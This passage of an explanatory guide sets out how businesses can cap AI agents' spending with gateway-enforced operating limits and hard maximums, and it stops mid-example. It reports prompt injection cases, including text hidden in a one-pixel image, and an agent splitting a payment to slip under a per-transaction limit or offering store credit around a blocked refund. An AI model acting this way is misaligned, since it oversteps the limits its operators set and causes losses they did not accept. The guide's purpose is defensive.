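# Setting limits for AI agents in business terms: operating limits, headroom and hard maximums

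## What it means to limit an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling software tools. Companies use agents to pay refunds, place orders, send messages and change records, tasks where a mistake costs money or reaches a customer. A limit is a set amount, such as a number of dollars refunded per day, and a rule for what happens when the agent reaches it. The rule may alert a person or stop the agent.

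A 2026 case described in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy Mandiant, shows what can happen when nothing stops an agent in time. A financial-services company had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. No attacker was involved. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the trouble began when the agent met a corrupted null value (a null marks a field as empty) and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent kept retrying, and each attempt set off more paid calls to other software. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that the agent made more than 15,000 high-cost calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

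The calls cost a little over $3 each on average, and more than four went out every second. A bookkeeper who saw one of them on an invoice would have had no reason to question it. As far as the published accounts show, the agent also stayed within its permissions, since the company had given it direct read and write access to its billing databases. The harm came from the total, which in this case was the agent's own running cost, but the same reasoning applies to money that an agent pays out to customers.

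### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it descriptions of tools it can use, such as one that looks up an order and one that pays a refund. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in the right format, such as "refund $40 on order 123", ordinary software extracts it and passes it to the payment system. The result returns to the model as text, and the model produces its next request. This loop repeats until the model's output ends the task or something outside stops it. In the ledger case, the result was a failure, and the next request was another attempt.

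Where a limit can go depends partly on what the model reads at each step. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a single prompt that combines the company's system instructions, the user's request, and material from the agent's memory or from outside. The system instructions, which most developers call the system prompt, are the standing text that sets out the agent's purpose and boundaries. According to the paper, current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. If a manager writes in the system prompt that the agent may refund no more than an order's value, the model receives that rule and the customer's email as one stream of text.

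Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts hostile instructions into material the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the model acts on them as if they came from the company. A person reading the same material may notice nothing. In the March 2026 edition of its report, Mandiant described a test in which its staff embedded text in an image displayed at one pixel by one pixel, and the model still read and followed the text.

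Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a much blunter attack, in which a customer with a $149 order simply tells a refund agent to refund $10,000. The demonstration shows why Google doesn't count a sentence in the system prompt as a hard boundary, because injection can get round it and a model update can change how the model responds to the same words. Google wrote both the agent and the attack, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed against working shops. Errors can also happen without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update" and has more than one Mike among their contacts.

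None of these failures, hostile or not, can cause a loss without a tool call. A gateway is software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each tool call before allowing or refusing it. Google's demonstration includes one called "Semantic Gateway", and Díaz and colleagues call theirs a "policy engine". To check a spending limit, ordinary code compares two numbers, so a customer's persuasive message does not change the result, provided that every payment goes through the gateway.

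### Operating limit, headroom and hard maximum

A workable limit has two levels, an operating limit and a hard maximum. Up to the operating limit, the agent works without triggering an alert. At the hard maximum, software outside the agent blocks further action, whatever the agent decides. Headroom is the distance between the two levels. Work may continue there, but crossing the operating limit sends an alert, or flag, to a named person called the limit owner. The limit owner accepts the loss that the limit allows, answers its flags and decides on restarts.

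To state the rule, let *T* be the total so far in the period, *a* the amount of the next action, *L* the operating limit and *M* the hard maximum.

- If *T + a* ≤ *L*, the gateway allows the action and nobody hears of it.
- If *L* < *T + a* ≤ *M*, the gateway allows the action, and the limit owner receives a flag when the total first enters this range.
- If *T + a* > *M*, the gateway refuses the action.

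The headroom is *M* − *L*. A company could use a single level, but if that level were close to normal work, it would halt the service on every busy day, and if it were far above normal work, nobody would learn of a fault until the loss had reached the most the company was willing to bear.

An invented example makes the scheme concrete; neither the shop nor its figures are real. An online shop has an agent that reads customers' requests, looks up their orders and pays refunds. It pays about 200 refunds a day averaging $40, or roughly $8,000 on a normal day. The shop has set these limits:

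| Limit | Level |
|---|---|
| Operating limit | $12,000 a day |
| Hard maximum | $20,000 a day |
| Largest single refund | $500 |

The headroom is therefore $8,000, which happens to equal a normal day's refunds. (Managers derive such levels from past daily totals and from the loss that the business can accept.)

Suppose the day's refunds total $11,980 and a request for $40 comes in. Paying it brings the total to $12,020, so the refund goes through and the limit owner is alerted. The refunds may all be deserved because a faulty batch of kettles has gone out, or someone may have found wording that makes the agent pay. The agent keeps working while the owner investigates. If the total reaches $19,980 and another $40 request arrives, the gateway refuses it because it would bring the total to $20,020. A $600 refund would fail whatever the day's total, because it exceeds the limit on single refunds.

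These limits don't ensure that the refunds are correct. The agent could pay a total of $8,000 to 200 customers who deserved nothing without triggering a flag. Díaz and colleagues concede that a policy engine's fixed rules may block a legitimate action, or allow a harmful one, in circumstances that the rules' writers did not foresee. They argue that such rules are valuable because they limit the worst case. By signing for $20,000 a day, the shop's manager accepts that the agent could wrongly pay out that much on its worst day, but preventing errors on ordinary days is a separate task.

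### Permissions, approvals, rate limits and alerts

Companies already control software in several ways that resemble limits, and they can easily mistake one of these controls for a limit.

| Control | What it settles | A rule of this kind for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which actions the agent may take | May pay refunds, may not change prices |
| Approval | Whether this particular action goes ahead | A person confirms the refund before the agent pays it |
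| Rate limit | How fast actions may follow one another | No more than ten refunds a minute |
| Alert | Who learns of something | An email goes out when refunds look high |
| Limit | How much the actions may add up to | No more than $20,000 a day |

A permission doesn't set an amount, so the same permission that lets an agent pay one refund lets it pay ten thousand. Permissions still greatly affect the size of a loss. In the ledger case, Churchill argues that the agent needed only to read the ledgers and at most propose corrections, so its write access to live billing data was unnecessary. Without that access, the loop could not have altered those records, but it would still have run up charges, and capping those requires a limit.

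An approval requires a person to confirm each action before the agent takes it. Díaz and colleagues want explicit human confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data and authorising significant payments. For routine work, approvals take too much time. If a member of the shop's staff needed two minutes to check each refund, 200 refunds would take six hours and forty minutes a day, and the shop would have little reason to run an agent. With a limit, the manager sets the total in advance and doesn't review individual cases.

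Rate limits cause the most confusion, partly because "$20,000 a day" is also worded as a rate. Engineers usually use the term to mean a cap on the number of requests per second or minute, often to protect a server from overload. Once that period ends, the caller can continue. Even a strict-sounding limit of ten refunds a minute therefore allows 14,400 refunds in 24 hours, or $576,000 at $40 each.

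The security organisation OWASP, which publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes the same gap in agents' running costs. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, OWASP's 2026 list gives the example of a conversation whose cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the agent reprocesses a growing history each time. No single request exceeds a rate limit, but the bill reaches hundreds of dollars across many sessions. SC Media also covers a simulation by the security company Forcepoint, in which a poisoned source kept giving a research agent new topics to look up. Without a budget, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, and stopped only because Forcepoint had capped the demonstration there. With a call budget, a limit on search depth and an automatic cut-off for runaway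 branching, it made one call, for $0.02. Because Forcepoint applied all three protections together, the effect of the budget alone is unknown.

An alert informs people but leaves the agent free to continue. It can still reduce the loss if someone acts on it. At a steady pace, the ledger agent was spending about $830 a minute, so an alert set at $5,000 would have fired after six minutes if the cost figures were live. If a person had then taken 15 minutes to cut the agent off, the loss would have been about $17,500 instead of $50,000. Churchill therefore goes somewhat too far when he writes that by the time a spending alert fires on a run like this, the run is over. But the final figure would have depended on how quickly someone read the message, so a manager could not have committed to it in advance. The flag at the operating limit is an alert with the same weakness, which the shop can tolerate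 because the hard maximum takes effect whether or not anyone reads the flag.

### A published example, and the trouble with names

Díaz and colleagues illustrate their policy engine with a spending limit that at first sight looks like the shop's. The engine automatically blocks any purchase over $500, requires the user's explicit confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500, and allows smaller ones. The limit has a lower level, an upper level and a band between them where a person must decide, and the engine enforces all three outside the model.

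Two differences matter in practice. First, a purchase in the middle band waits for the user's approval, whereas work in the headroom continues while the limit owner looks into it. Second, the example applies to each purchase separately, so an agent could make 200 purchases of $99 each, spending $19,800, without anyone having to confirm anything. Applied to the ledger agent's paid calls, at a little over $3 each, the rule would have let the typical call through 15,000 times. Díaz and colleagues say that a policy engine can take the chain of previous actions into account, so the problem lies in this rule and not in policy engines generally. Readers therefore have reason to ask whether any figure offered as a limit applies to one action or to a running total.

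The names don't help much with that question because the vocabulary is not standardised. Churchill uses the term "ceiling", Forcepoint uses "call budget", and Díaz and colleagues use "spending limit". Google Cloud Community's *10 tips for governing AI agents* recommends considering "rate-limiting alerts that require human authorization beyond certain spend thresholds". This phrase combines a rate limit, an alert, an approval and a spending total in a single control, so a buyer who asked for it could receive any of the four.

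"Headroom" is especially easy to misread because some products use it for whatever remains before the stop. Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives*, the documentation for a program that runs several coding agents at once, defines a measurement of the "remaining headroom" before the budget runs out. By that definition, the refund shop would have $20,000 of headroom each morning and $12,000 after a normal day's refunds. By the definition above, it always has $8,000, because both levels are fixed. Bernstein issues a warning at 80% of the budget and a critical warning at 95%, when it also queues non-essential work for shutdown, and it stops at 100%. The default budget is zero, which the program treats as unlimited, so these three levels have no effect until somebody enters a figure.

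## The unit of measure: what a manager can sign for

Setting a limit requires first choosing what to count. The refund shop counts dollars refunded. It could also have counted the agent's tool calls or the cost of running it, and each of those limits would have caught some faults and missed others.

An agent's limits can be set in three kinds of units. The first measures the resources the agent consumes, which engineers count in tool calls, minutes of running time and tokens (the words and word fragments that model providers use to meter text). The second is the money providers charge for those resources. The third measures the agent's effects on the business, such as dollars refunded, invoices paid, customers contacted, records changed or the percentage by which prices move. A manager can sign only for a business measure, meaning a quantity whose consequences the manager understands and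 can accept in writing. Money spent on computing and many of the business effects qualify, but token counts hardly ever do.

### Running costs and business effects

Suppose the shop's agent uses 10 cents of computing on each refund, or $20 on a normal day of 200 refunds. Then someone finds wording that makes the agent refund $100 where it would have refunded $40. The day's 200 refunds come to $20,000, which is the hard maximum, and the computing still costs $20. If the fraud is instead 40 refunds of $500 each, the shop still pays out $20,000 but the computing costs only $4, so a manager who watched only running costs would think the day had cost less than usual.

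An agent's running costs can also rise without any change in what it pays out. The ledger agent ran up $50,000 in cloud charges without paying a customer anything. Microsoft (2026), in a walkthrough of its cost tools, describes a fictional bank whose agent prepares fraud cases for analysts at about 10 cents a case. A bigger model and a reworked prompt raised that to about 40 cents, and the analysts noticed no difference in the work. These figures come from a demonstration on synthetic data, so they show how costs can rise but not what is typical. The same change at the shop would raise the computing bill from $20 to $80 a day and leave refunds at $8,000. The shop therefore needs one limit on refunds and another on running costs.

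### What 50 million tokens cost

Microsoft's *The Economics of Agent Optimization* (September 2026) acknowledged that Foundry, the company's platform for building and running agents, enforced limits in tokens while finance departments planned running costs in dollars. Microsoft wrote that a token quota has no fixed dollar value because token prices vary by model and offer.

The arithmetic shows how wide the range is. Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes:

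cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

where both prices are per million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, Price Per Token's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 API Pricing 2026* (2026) lists $3 for input and $15 for output. Fifty million tokens therefore cost $150 if they are all input and $750 if they are all output. A run with 40 million in and 10 million out costs $270. A manager who signed for 50 million tokens would have signed for any of these sums.

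Most models also have more than two prices. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists rates for Claude Opus 5 from $0.25 to $25 per million tokens, before any regional surcharge. The lowest rate is for cached input, which is text the provider has stored from an earlier request, when it is used in jobs that can wait. Caching matters a lot for agents because they resend much of the same text at every step. If a developer adds the current time to the top of the prompt, the text no longer matches the stored copy, and the provider charges the full input price. On Sonnet 4.6, that makes the repeated text ten times as expensive, though the token count has barely changed.

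The spread is wider still across models. Journal du Net's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* lists prices from $0.10 per million input tokens for the small models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 to $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 50 million tokens could cost $5 or $2,500. The French business site also ran models from the two companies on four business tasks, including extracting data from 20 invoices and removing duplicates from a customer file. Averaged over three runs per model, the cost of the same task differed by a factor of up to eight. Models need different numbers of tokens for the same work, so a manager can't work out what a task will cost from the price list alone.

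Prices also change. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 for input and $40 for output on its new models, down from $10 and $50 on their predecessors. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites data from the expense-management company Ramp showing that growth in businesses' AI spending has slowed while their token use has kept rising. Ramp's economist attributes this mostly to falling prices.

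### Limits in dollars, and whose dollars they are

Software companies have begun to offer limits in money. On 5 June, the network company Cloudflare (2026) announced budgets "set in dollars, not tokens" for its AI Gateway, which passes requests from a customer's applications to model providers. When spending reaches the budget, the gateway blocks further requests by default, but a customer can choose to send them to a cheaper model instead.

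Microsoft followed in November. According to its *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026), a Foundry customer can now set a budget in US dollars or tokens for a project, a model, an agent or a single session. The software converts tokens to dollars using a snapshot of the customer's negotiated prices, or retail prices if there are none. Microsoft doesn't yet reconcile the running total with the bill, and the total tends to be slightly high, so the limit takes effect a little early. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still listed the feature as a public preview on 24 November, and Microsoft advises against using it in production. The gap that Microsoft described in September is closing, but companies that want a finished product may have to wait.

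These products measure the agent's consumption in dollars. They sit between the agent and the model, whereas the gateway that checks refunds sits between the agent and its tools, so their dollar budgets don't limit what the agent pays out. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial for a similar product, shows how to block an engineer's access at $400 a month. If the shop gave its refund agent the same budget, $400 would cover the computing for 4,000 refunds, or $160,000 at $40 each. Buyers can easily miss the difference, because both limits are in dollars and both vendors may call their product a gateway.

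### The argument for counting tokens

Some vendors prefer to set limits in tokens rather than dollars. Zapvol's *Controls and ROI*, a guide for companies considering its agents, argues that a dollar budget silently allows less work when a model's price rises and more when it falls. Zapvol therefore caps its plans in tokens, from 2 million a day on the smallest to 80 million on the largest, and its customers need no new quota when they change models.

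Zapvol is right that the amount of work a dollar limit allows can drift, but with a token limit the amount of money drifts instead. If a company with a limit of 50 million tokens switches from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, its maximum spend rises from $750 to $2,500 without anyone changing the limit. That is worse for a manager who has accepted a certain loss, because the increase may go unnoticed until the invoice arrives, whereas a dollar limit that has become too tight stops the agent early and someone complains the same day.

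The number of tokens needed for the same work can also change between models. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) reports that Claude models since version 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones did. A fixed token limit therefore covers about 23% less text on the newer models.

A better argument for tokens is that software can count them without a price list. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* applies only to models with known prices and describes its cost figures as best-effort estimates, whereas a token limit would work even on a model that nobody had priced. An engineer can therefore place a token limit underneath the dollar limit that the manager signed. The safe way to set it is to divide the dollar limit by the highest price any token could have. For $150 on Sonnet 4.6, where that price is $15 per million tokens, the result is 10 million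 tokens. But most tokens cost less than that, so with four input tokens for every output token, the agent would stop after spending $54. A looser limit based on the usual mix of input and output tokens would leave less of the budget unused, but the agent could overspend if the mix changed, and the engineer would have to recalculate whenever the company changed models.

Tokens also suit a company that wants to divide capacity among staff. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes how the advertising agency Roast allots each employee tokens within its subscription. Other companies in the article set their limits in dollars. Apple is capping its engineers at $200 a day, according to a Bloomberg report that Digiday cites, and the agency PMG has a daily limit of $50.

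### Five tests of a good unit

A unit that works for one kind of action may be useless for another. Five tests help to sort them.

1. The limit owner can name the loss that the limit implies. With $20,000 of refunds, the shop can lose $20,000. With 5,000 tool calls, nobody can name the loss without knowing what each call does.
2. Software can count the amount before the action runs. The tool call "refund $40 on order 123" contains its own amount. Running costs do worse here, because the software learns the final token count only when the model has finished its answer.
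3. Amounts add up. Two refunds of $40 and $60 make $100, and $100 means the same thing however the agent reached it.
4. Each amount belongs to one agent. If two agents and a member of staff all pay refunds through the same account, a limit on that account may stop the wrong one.
5. It is hard to meet the number while defeating its purpose. If the shop limited the number of refunds, the agent could stay within the limit and pay out far more, simply by making each refund larger.

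The fourth test often fails because of shared credentials. Cloudflare describes companies that give every engineer the same access key and then can't explain the bill at the end of the month. Its remedy is to give each agent a named identity. But when the customer's application attaches the agent's name to each request, Cloudflare's gateway accepts the name without verifying it. For a hard maximum, the name should come from a credential that the agent can't alter.

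Failing the fifth test doesn't require any intent by the agent. Suppose the gateway refuses a refund, but the agent also has a tool that issues store credit. A model trained to be helpful may well offer the customer credit instead, and the shop takes a similar loss that doesn't count toward its refund limit.

### Refunds, emails, deletions and prices

The table applies the tests to the unit that a manager would probably think of first for each kind of work.

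| Test | Dollars refunded | Marketing emails sent | Records deleted | Percentage price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can name the loss | Yes, it is the amount itself | Only if the text is fixed | Only if staff can restore the records | Not without sales or stock figures |
| Software can count it beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes linked records | Yes |
| Amounts add up | Yes | Emails do, customers reached may not | Poorly, since records differ in value | No |
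| Belongs to one agent | Yes, with separate credentials | Yes, with separate credentials | Yes, with separate credentials | The change does, the lost sales may not |
| Hard to defeat | Mostly, but store credit goes uncounted | Text messages go uncounted | Blanked-out records go uncounted | Repeated small cuts go uncounted |

The refund limit needs only one change, which is to count store credit, discount codes and replacement goods at face value towards the same $20,000. Otherwise the agent could cause the same loss through a tool that has no limit.

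Marketing emails are harder, because 5,000 emails might reach 5,000 customers once or 500 customers ten times each. A better unit is the number of customers contacted, with a cap on messages to each one. The loss still depends on what the email contains. Suppose two in every thousand recipients of an ordinary promotion stop buying from the shop, and each was worth $50 a year. An email to 5,000 people then loses the shop ten customers, or $500 a year. If the same email mistakenly promises everyone a $20 voucher and the shop honours it, the loss could reach $100,000. A manager can therefore sign for a number of customers only after a person has approved the text.

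The number of records deleted is a poor measure of loss because records are so unequal. An abandoned shopping basket and a customer's whole order history may each count as one, and deleting a customer can also remove the linked orders and addresses. The shop can make the number meaningful by having "delete" move records to an archive from which staff can restore them, so that the loss is mostly staff time. At a minute per record, restoring 1,000 records takes about 17 hours, and a manager can decide whether that is tolerable. For permanent deletion, the shop can set the hard maximum to zero, which withdraws the permission.

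A percentage is the natural way to talk about prices and a bad way to limit them. An agent that may cut a price by no more than 10% at a time can do so ten times in a row, and a $50 kettle then sells for $17.43. Nor does a 10% cut on kettles plus a 10% cut on toasters add up to any amount that a manager could use. A better unit is the revenue that the shop could give up:

exposure = (reference price − new price) × units in stock

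A person sets the reference price, so repeated cuts count from the same starting point. With 400 kettles in stock, a cut from $50 to $45 has an exposure of $2,000. A misplaced decimal point that takes the price to $5 has an exposure of $18,000, and the gateway can calculate this before the price changes. Exposure overstates the likely loss, because the shop won't usually sell its whole stock before someone notices. Exposure also doesn't cover price rises, which lose sales and annoy customers, so those still need a percentage cap above the reference price.

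### Harms that no count captures

Some harms have no price a manager could defend. An agent may send one customer's address to another, or write something callous to a customer returning a gift meant for a relative who has died. The shop could assign such an event $1,000 and add it to the refund total, but the figure would be arbitrary, and the manager would in effect be signing for twenty disclosures of private data a day. Counting the people affected is more honest. If the owner would accept no such cases, the agent needs a narrower permission or a person's approval, because a spending limit won't help.

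A refund limit also fails to catch wrongful refusals. If the agent wrongly turns down every request, the day's refunds total $0, which is within the limit. Customers with fair claims lose money, and the shop may learn of it only from complaints. Every limit on what an agent does has this weakness, and a tight one may add to the problem by blocking deserved refunds too.

A limit may not be enough for irreversible actions. Zapvol holds that an agent shouldn't email clients, make payments or publish content without at least some human involvement. Taken literally, this would rule out the shop's arrangement, since a refund is a payment. The rule seems too broad, because even if the shop can't recover a mistaken $40 refund, it knows it has lost only $40.

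Whether a loss has a maximum matters more than whether it can be reversed. A refund has a maximum loss, so a limit can be set on the total of such losses. Nobody can say in advance how much a public statement or the deletion of the only copy of a contract could lose the company, so Zapvol's advice holds for those actions.

Managers also have to choose between gross and net amounts. Suppose the agent refunds $40 for a kettle, the customer sends it back and the shop resells it for $30. The net loss is $10, but the shop can't know that when it issues the refund. A net limit can also hide errors. If the agent wrongly pays out $15,000 and then wrongly charges other customers $15,000, the net total is zero even though both sets of transactions were wrong. The hard maximum should therefore count gross refunds, without crediting money that comes back. Net figures are useful afterwards for working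 out what the day cost.

Small errors can continue for months within any sensible limit. If 5% of the shop's 200 daily refunds are undeserved, the shop loses $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, while its refunds stay within the normal range. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because the wrong refunds look like the right ones, but checking a random sample each day would. At a 5% error rate, a sample of 20 refunds has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong one, and the chance rises above 99% over five days. At two minutes per refund, the checks take 40 minutes a day.

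### Cost per accepted outcome

OpenAI's *How to manage AI investments in the agentic era* (2026) recommends tracking a different measure, "cost per accepted outcome", for important work. In customer support the outcome might be a resolved case, and in engineering a tested change that passes review. The cost includes the model, the tools, failed attempts and the time people spend on review.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per resolved case. Suppose one model costs the shop $20 a day and leaves 20 of 200 cases for staff to redo, while another costs $5 and leaves 80. If each redone case takes staff five minutes at $30 an hour, the first model costs $70 a day including staff time, or 35 cents per resolved case. The second costs $205, or about $1.03 per resolved case. An earlier instalment of Microsoft's *The Economics of Agent Optimization* also argues that a business cares about the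 cost of a successful outcome, not the price of a token.

As a hard maximum, though, the measure fails most of the five tests. It is a ratio, so it doesn't limit the total. The cost can be 35 cents per case whether there are 200 cases or 200,000. Acceptance also comes after the action, sometimes days later when a customer reopens the case, so a gateway can't check it in advance. Early in the day, before anyone has accepted anything, the calculation divides by zero.

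The measure can also leave out the agent's effect on the business. Zapvol gives the example of an inbox-sorting task that costs $10 of a person's time or $0.19 of the agent's. In its calculation, a 5% failure rate lowers the saving from $9.81 to $8.81 per task, counting wasted tokens and the cost of redoing the work. If a refund agent failed at the same rate and each failure also sent $40 to someone who wasn't owed it, the average saving would fall by another $2.

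The definition of "accepted" matters even more. If the shop counts a case as resolved when the customer is satisfied, an agent that refunds everyone who asks will score very well, with few repeat attempts and few cases for staff to redo.

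## The scope of a limit: per action, per customer, per day

A limit of $500 could apply to each refund, each order, each customer or a whole day. If it applies to each refund, the shop's agent could pay out up to $100,000 by making 200 refunds in a day, whereas a daily limit would hold the total to $500. A limit therefore needs a stated scope, which is the set of actions whose amounts the gateway adds up before comparing the total with the maximum.

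| Scope | What the gateway adds up | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| One refund | Only the amount of that refund | Several refunds on the same order |
| One order | All refunds on that order | The same customer's other orders |
| One customer | All refunds to that customer | A person with several accounts |
| One task | All refunds in one conversation | A customer who starts a new conversation |
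| One day | All refunds in that day | Slow losses over weeks |
| One agent | Everything that agent pays out | Payments by other agents |
| All agents together | Everything that any agent pays out | Payments that bypass the gateway |

Most limits combine several of these scopes. The shop's $20,000 covers one day, every customer and, for now, a single agent.

### Splitting a refund

Suppose a customer wants $1,800 back for an espresso machine. The shop limits each refund to $500, so the gateway rejects a call for the full amount. The agent then issues four refunds of $450. Each is under the limit, and on a normal day the shop's total refunds stay below $12,000, the level above which the limit owner gets a flag. The shop has paid $1,800 on one order, although its manager thought no more than $500 could go out without a person looking at it.

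A limit on the total refunded per order catches this. If the shop allows $500 per order instead of $500 per refund, the first $450 refund goes through and the gateway refuses the second, because it would bring the order's refunds to $900. Capping refunds at the price of the order is sensible for other reasons, but it wouldn't have helped here because the customer had paid $1,800.

An agent can split a payment even when the customer isn't dishonest. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found that a language model with access to a transfer tool split a payment to fit a per-transaction limit, although it had refused the same request when it could only write text.

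### Checks that pass one by one

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider class of failures, in which every step of an agent's work passes its own check but the work as a whole breaks the company's policy. Three of the paper's four authors work for the vendor runctrl.ai. The paper explains how such failures arise, but its examples are invented, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

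A "cumulative sum violation" occurs when individually acceptable actions together pass a limit because nothing checks the total. For example, company policy might allow an agent that buys office supplies to spend at most $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, and spends $270 because no software adds up the day's purchases. The espresso machine refund fails in the same way, except that the limit applies to an order instead of a day.

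By contrast, "threshold laundering", which need not be deliberate, occurs when software checks the total too early. In the paper's insurance example, a manager must review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the application passes the check and is processed automatically. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't repeat the check, and the applicant gets an automatic quote.

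The same could happen at the shop if the gateway approved a $480 refund and a later step added $35 for return postage before the money went out, making the payment $515. The shop could fix this with its existing limit by checking the final amount at the moment of payment. A cumulative sum violation takes more work to fix because the shop has to start keeping a total.

Kurady and colleagues argue that running every check last works for one quantity but fails when several quantities become final at different steps, as losses, premiums and exposure do in an insurance application. This is a good reason for caution in long approval processes. It matters less for refunds, because the gateway sits directly in front of the payment tool and the amount in the call is normally the amount paid.

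### How people behave near a threshold

Public officials worked under per-purchase limits long before agents did, and economists have measured how they respond. In Colombia, a public body can use a quick, simplified procedure for purchases up to a certain value. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found 49,631 more purchases just below that value than a smooth distribution would place there. The excess made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the threshold. The threshold depends on each body's budget and moves every January with the minimum wage, and the cluster moved with it, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the excess.

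Most of these purchases don't appear to be pieces of larger ones. Purchases just under the threshold were only slightly more likely than other small purchases to be accompanied by a similar purchase by the same body from the same supplier within 45 days. The difference was 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2%. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, distinguish splitting from "contract shifting", in which an official lowers the estimated value of a single contract. They find that shifting is the main method at Colombia's lower threshold, while splitting seems to be the main one at the higher threshold, above which a full public tender is compulsory.

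Their explanation is that each extra contract means more paperwork for the official, which isn't worth the trouble for small purchases. If that is right, the human figures probably understate how much splitting to expect from agents, because a second refund costs about 10 cents of computing and takes the shop's agent no effort.

Colombian officials can also legally do something close to threshold laundering, because the law lets a buyer enlarge a contract by up to 50% after awarding it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that 46.2% of the contracts officials had kept just under the tender threshold ended above it. An agent could do the same with any tool that can change an amount after the gateway has approved it, such as one that edits an order or tops up a voucher. Each such change has to count as a new action, with its own check against the total.

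The studies disagree about how much harm the clustering does. At the tender threshold, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that contracts kept just below the line attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it (3.5 against 7.0) and obtained smaller discounts. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm at the lower threshold. Carril's *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2022) also found clustering in US federal purchasing, but the contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards. It is also unclear who is most likely to keep contracts below a threshold. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found the practice in Italian administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. In Colombia, local governments with elected leaders did more of it than national agencies.

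To check for clustering, the shop can compare the number of refunds between $475 and $500 each month with the number between $450 and $475. If the upper group is much larger, customers or the agent have probably adapted to the limit. Clustering is only a symptom, so a person should read a sample of those cases before anyone changes the limit. Many of the refunds may be deserved.

### Fixed and rolling windows

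A daily limit also needs a definition of a day. The simplest is the calendar day, with the total resetting to zero at midnight. Suppose someone finds wording that makes the agent issue refunds and collects $20,000 between 11 p.m. and midnight on Monday. The gateway refuses the next refund, but after midnight they collect another $20,000 by 1 a.m. The shop has lost $40,000 in two hours, through only 80 refunds of $500 each, without exceeding the limit on either day.

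A rolling window prevents this by adding up the refunds from the last 24 hours. At one minute past midnight, the total still includes Monday night's $20,000 in refunds, so the gateway still blocks new ones. It can allow more only from 11 p.m. on Tuesday, when the oldest of those refunds drop out of the window.

The difference shrinks over longer periods. If *M* is the daily maximum, then in any stretch of *n* times 24 hours:

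- a fixed daily window allows up to (*n* + 1) × *M*
- a rolling 24-hour window allows up to *n* × *M*

This is because a stretch that starts partway through a day touches one more calendar day than its length in days. The worst case is $40,000 rather than $20,000 over 24 hours, and $620,000 rather than $600,000 over 30 days. The choice therefore matters most to a manager who wants to know how much money could go out overnight, before anyone reads a flag.

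A rolling window is the better choice for the hard maximum, but it can delay refunds on busy days. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to $20,000 of deserved refunds between 9 a.m. and noon on Tuesday, customers who ask that afternoon have to wait until Wednesday morning. With a fixed window, the agent could resume at midnight. A rolling total also won't match the shop's daily accounts, so staff may find it harder to check. A company could instead keep the fixed window and halve the maximum, so that no 24-hour period exceeds the original amount. But the shop's maximum would then be $10,000 a day, below its operating limit of $12,000, and the agent would stop on days that the shop regards as ordinary.

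Products use different kinds of window, and their labels can be misleading. Cloudflare lets customers choose between fixed and rolling windows for its spending limits. OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*, an earlier version of its rules for employees' use of ChatGPT, described a weekly limit that reset "on a rolling basis". But the week began with a member's first message that used credits, the unit in which OpenAI charged for advanced features, so this was a fixed window whose start depended on the member. A member with a cap of 600 credits could have used most of them in the last hours of one week and 600 more at the start of the next.

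The time zone in which a limit resets is also worth checking. Under OpenAI's current rules, *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, monthly limits reset by default on the first of the month in UTC, the international reference time. For a shop in California, a daily limit that reset at midnight UTC would start again at 4 or 5 in the afternoon, during trading hours.

A daily window can also be too short. If the agent pays $11,900 every day, it never reaches the operating limit, yet after 30 days it has paid $357,000, compared with $240,000 in a normal month. Suppose the shop adds a second operating limit of $300,000 over 30 days, and the higher payments begin on the first of the month. A total that resets monthly passes $300,000 on the 26th day, while a rolling total passes it on the 16th because it still includes normal days from the month before.

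### When several limits apply

With more than one limit in force, a company needs a rule for combining them. For limits on losses, the safe rule is that an action must fit within every limit that covers it. The largest refund the gateway can allow is then

room = the smallest value of (maximum − total so far) among all the limits that apply.

Suppose the shop limits refunds to $500 per order, $1,000 per customer in 30 days and $20,000 in any 24 hours, and a customer asks for $300.

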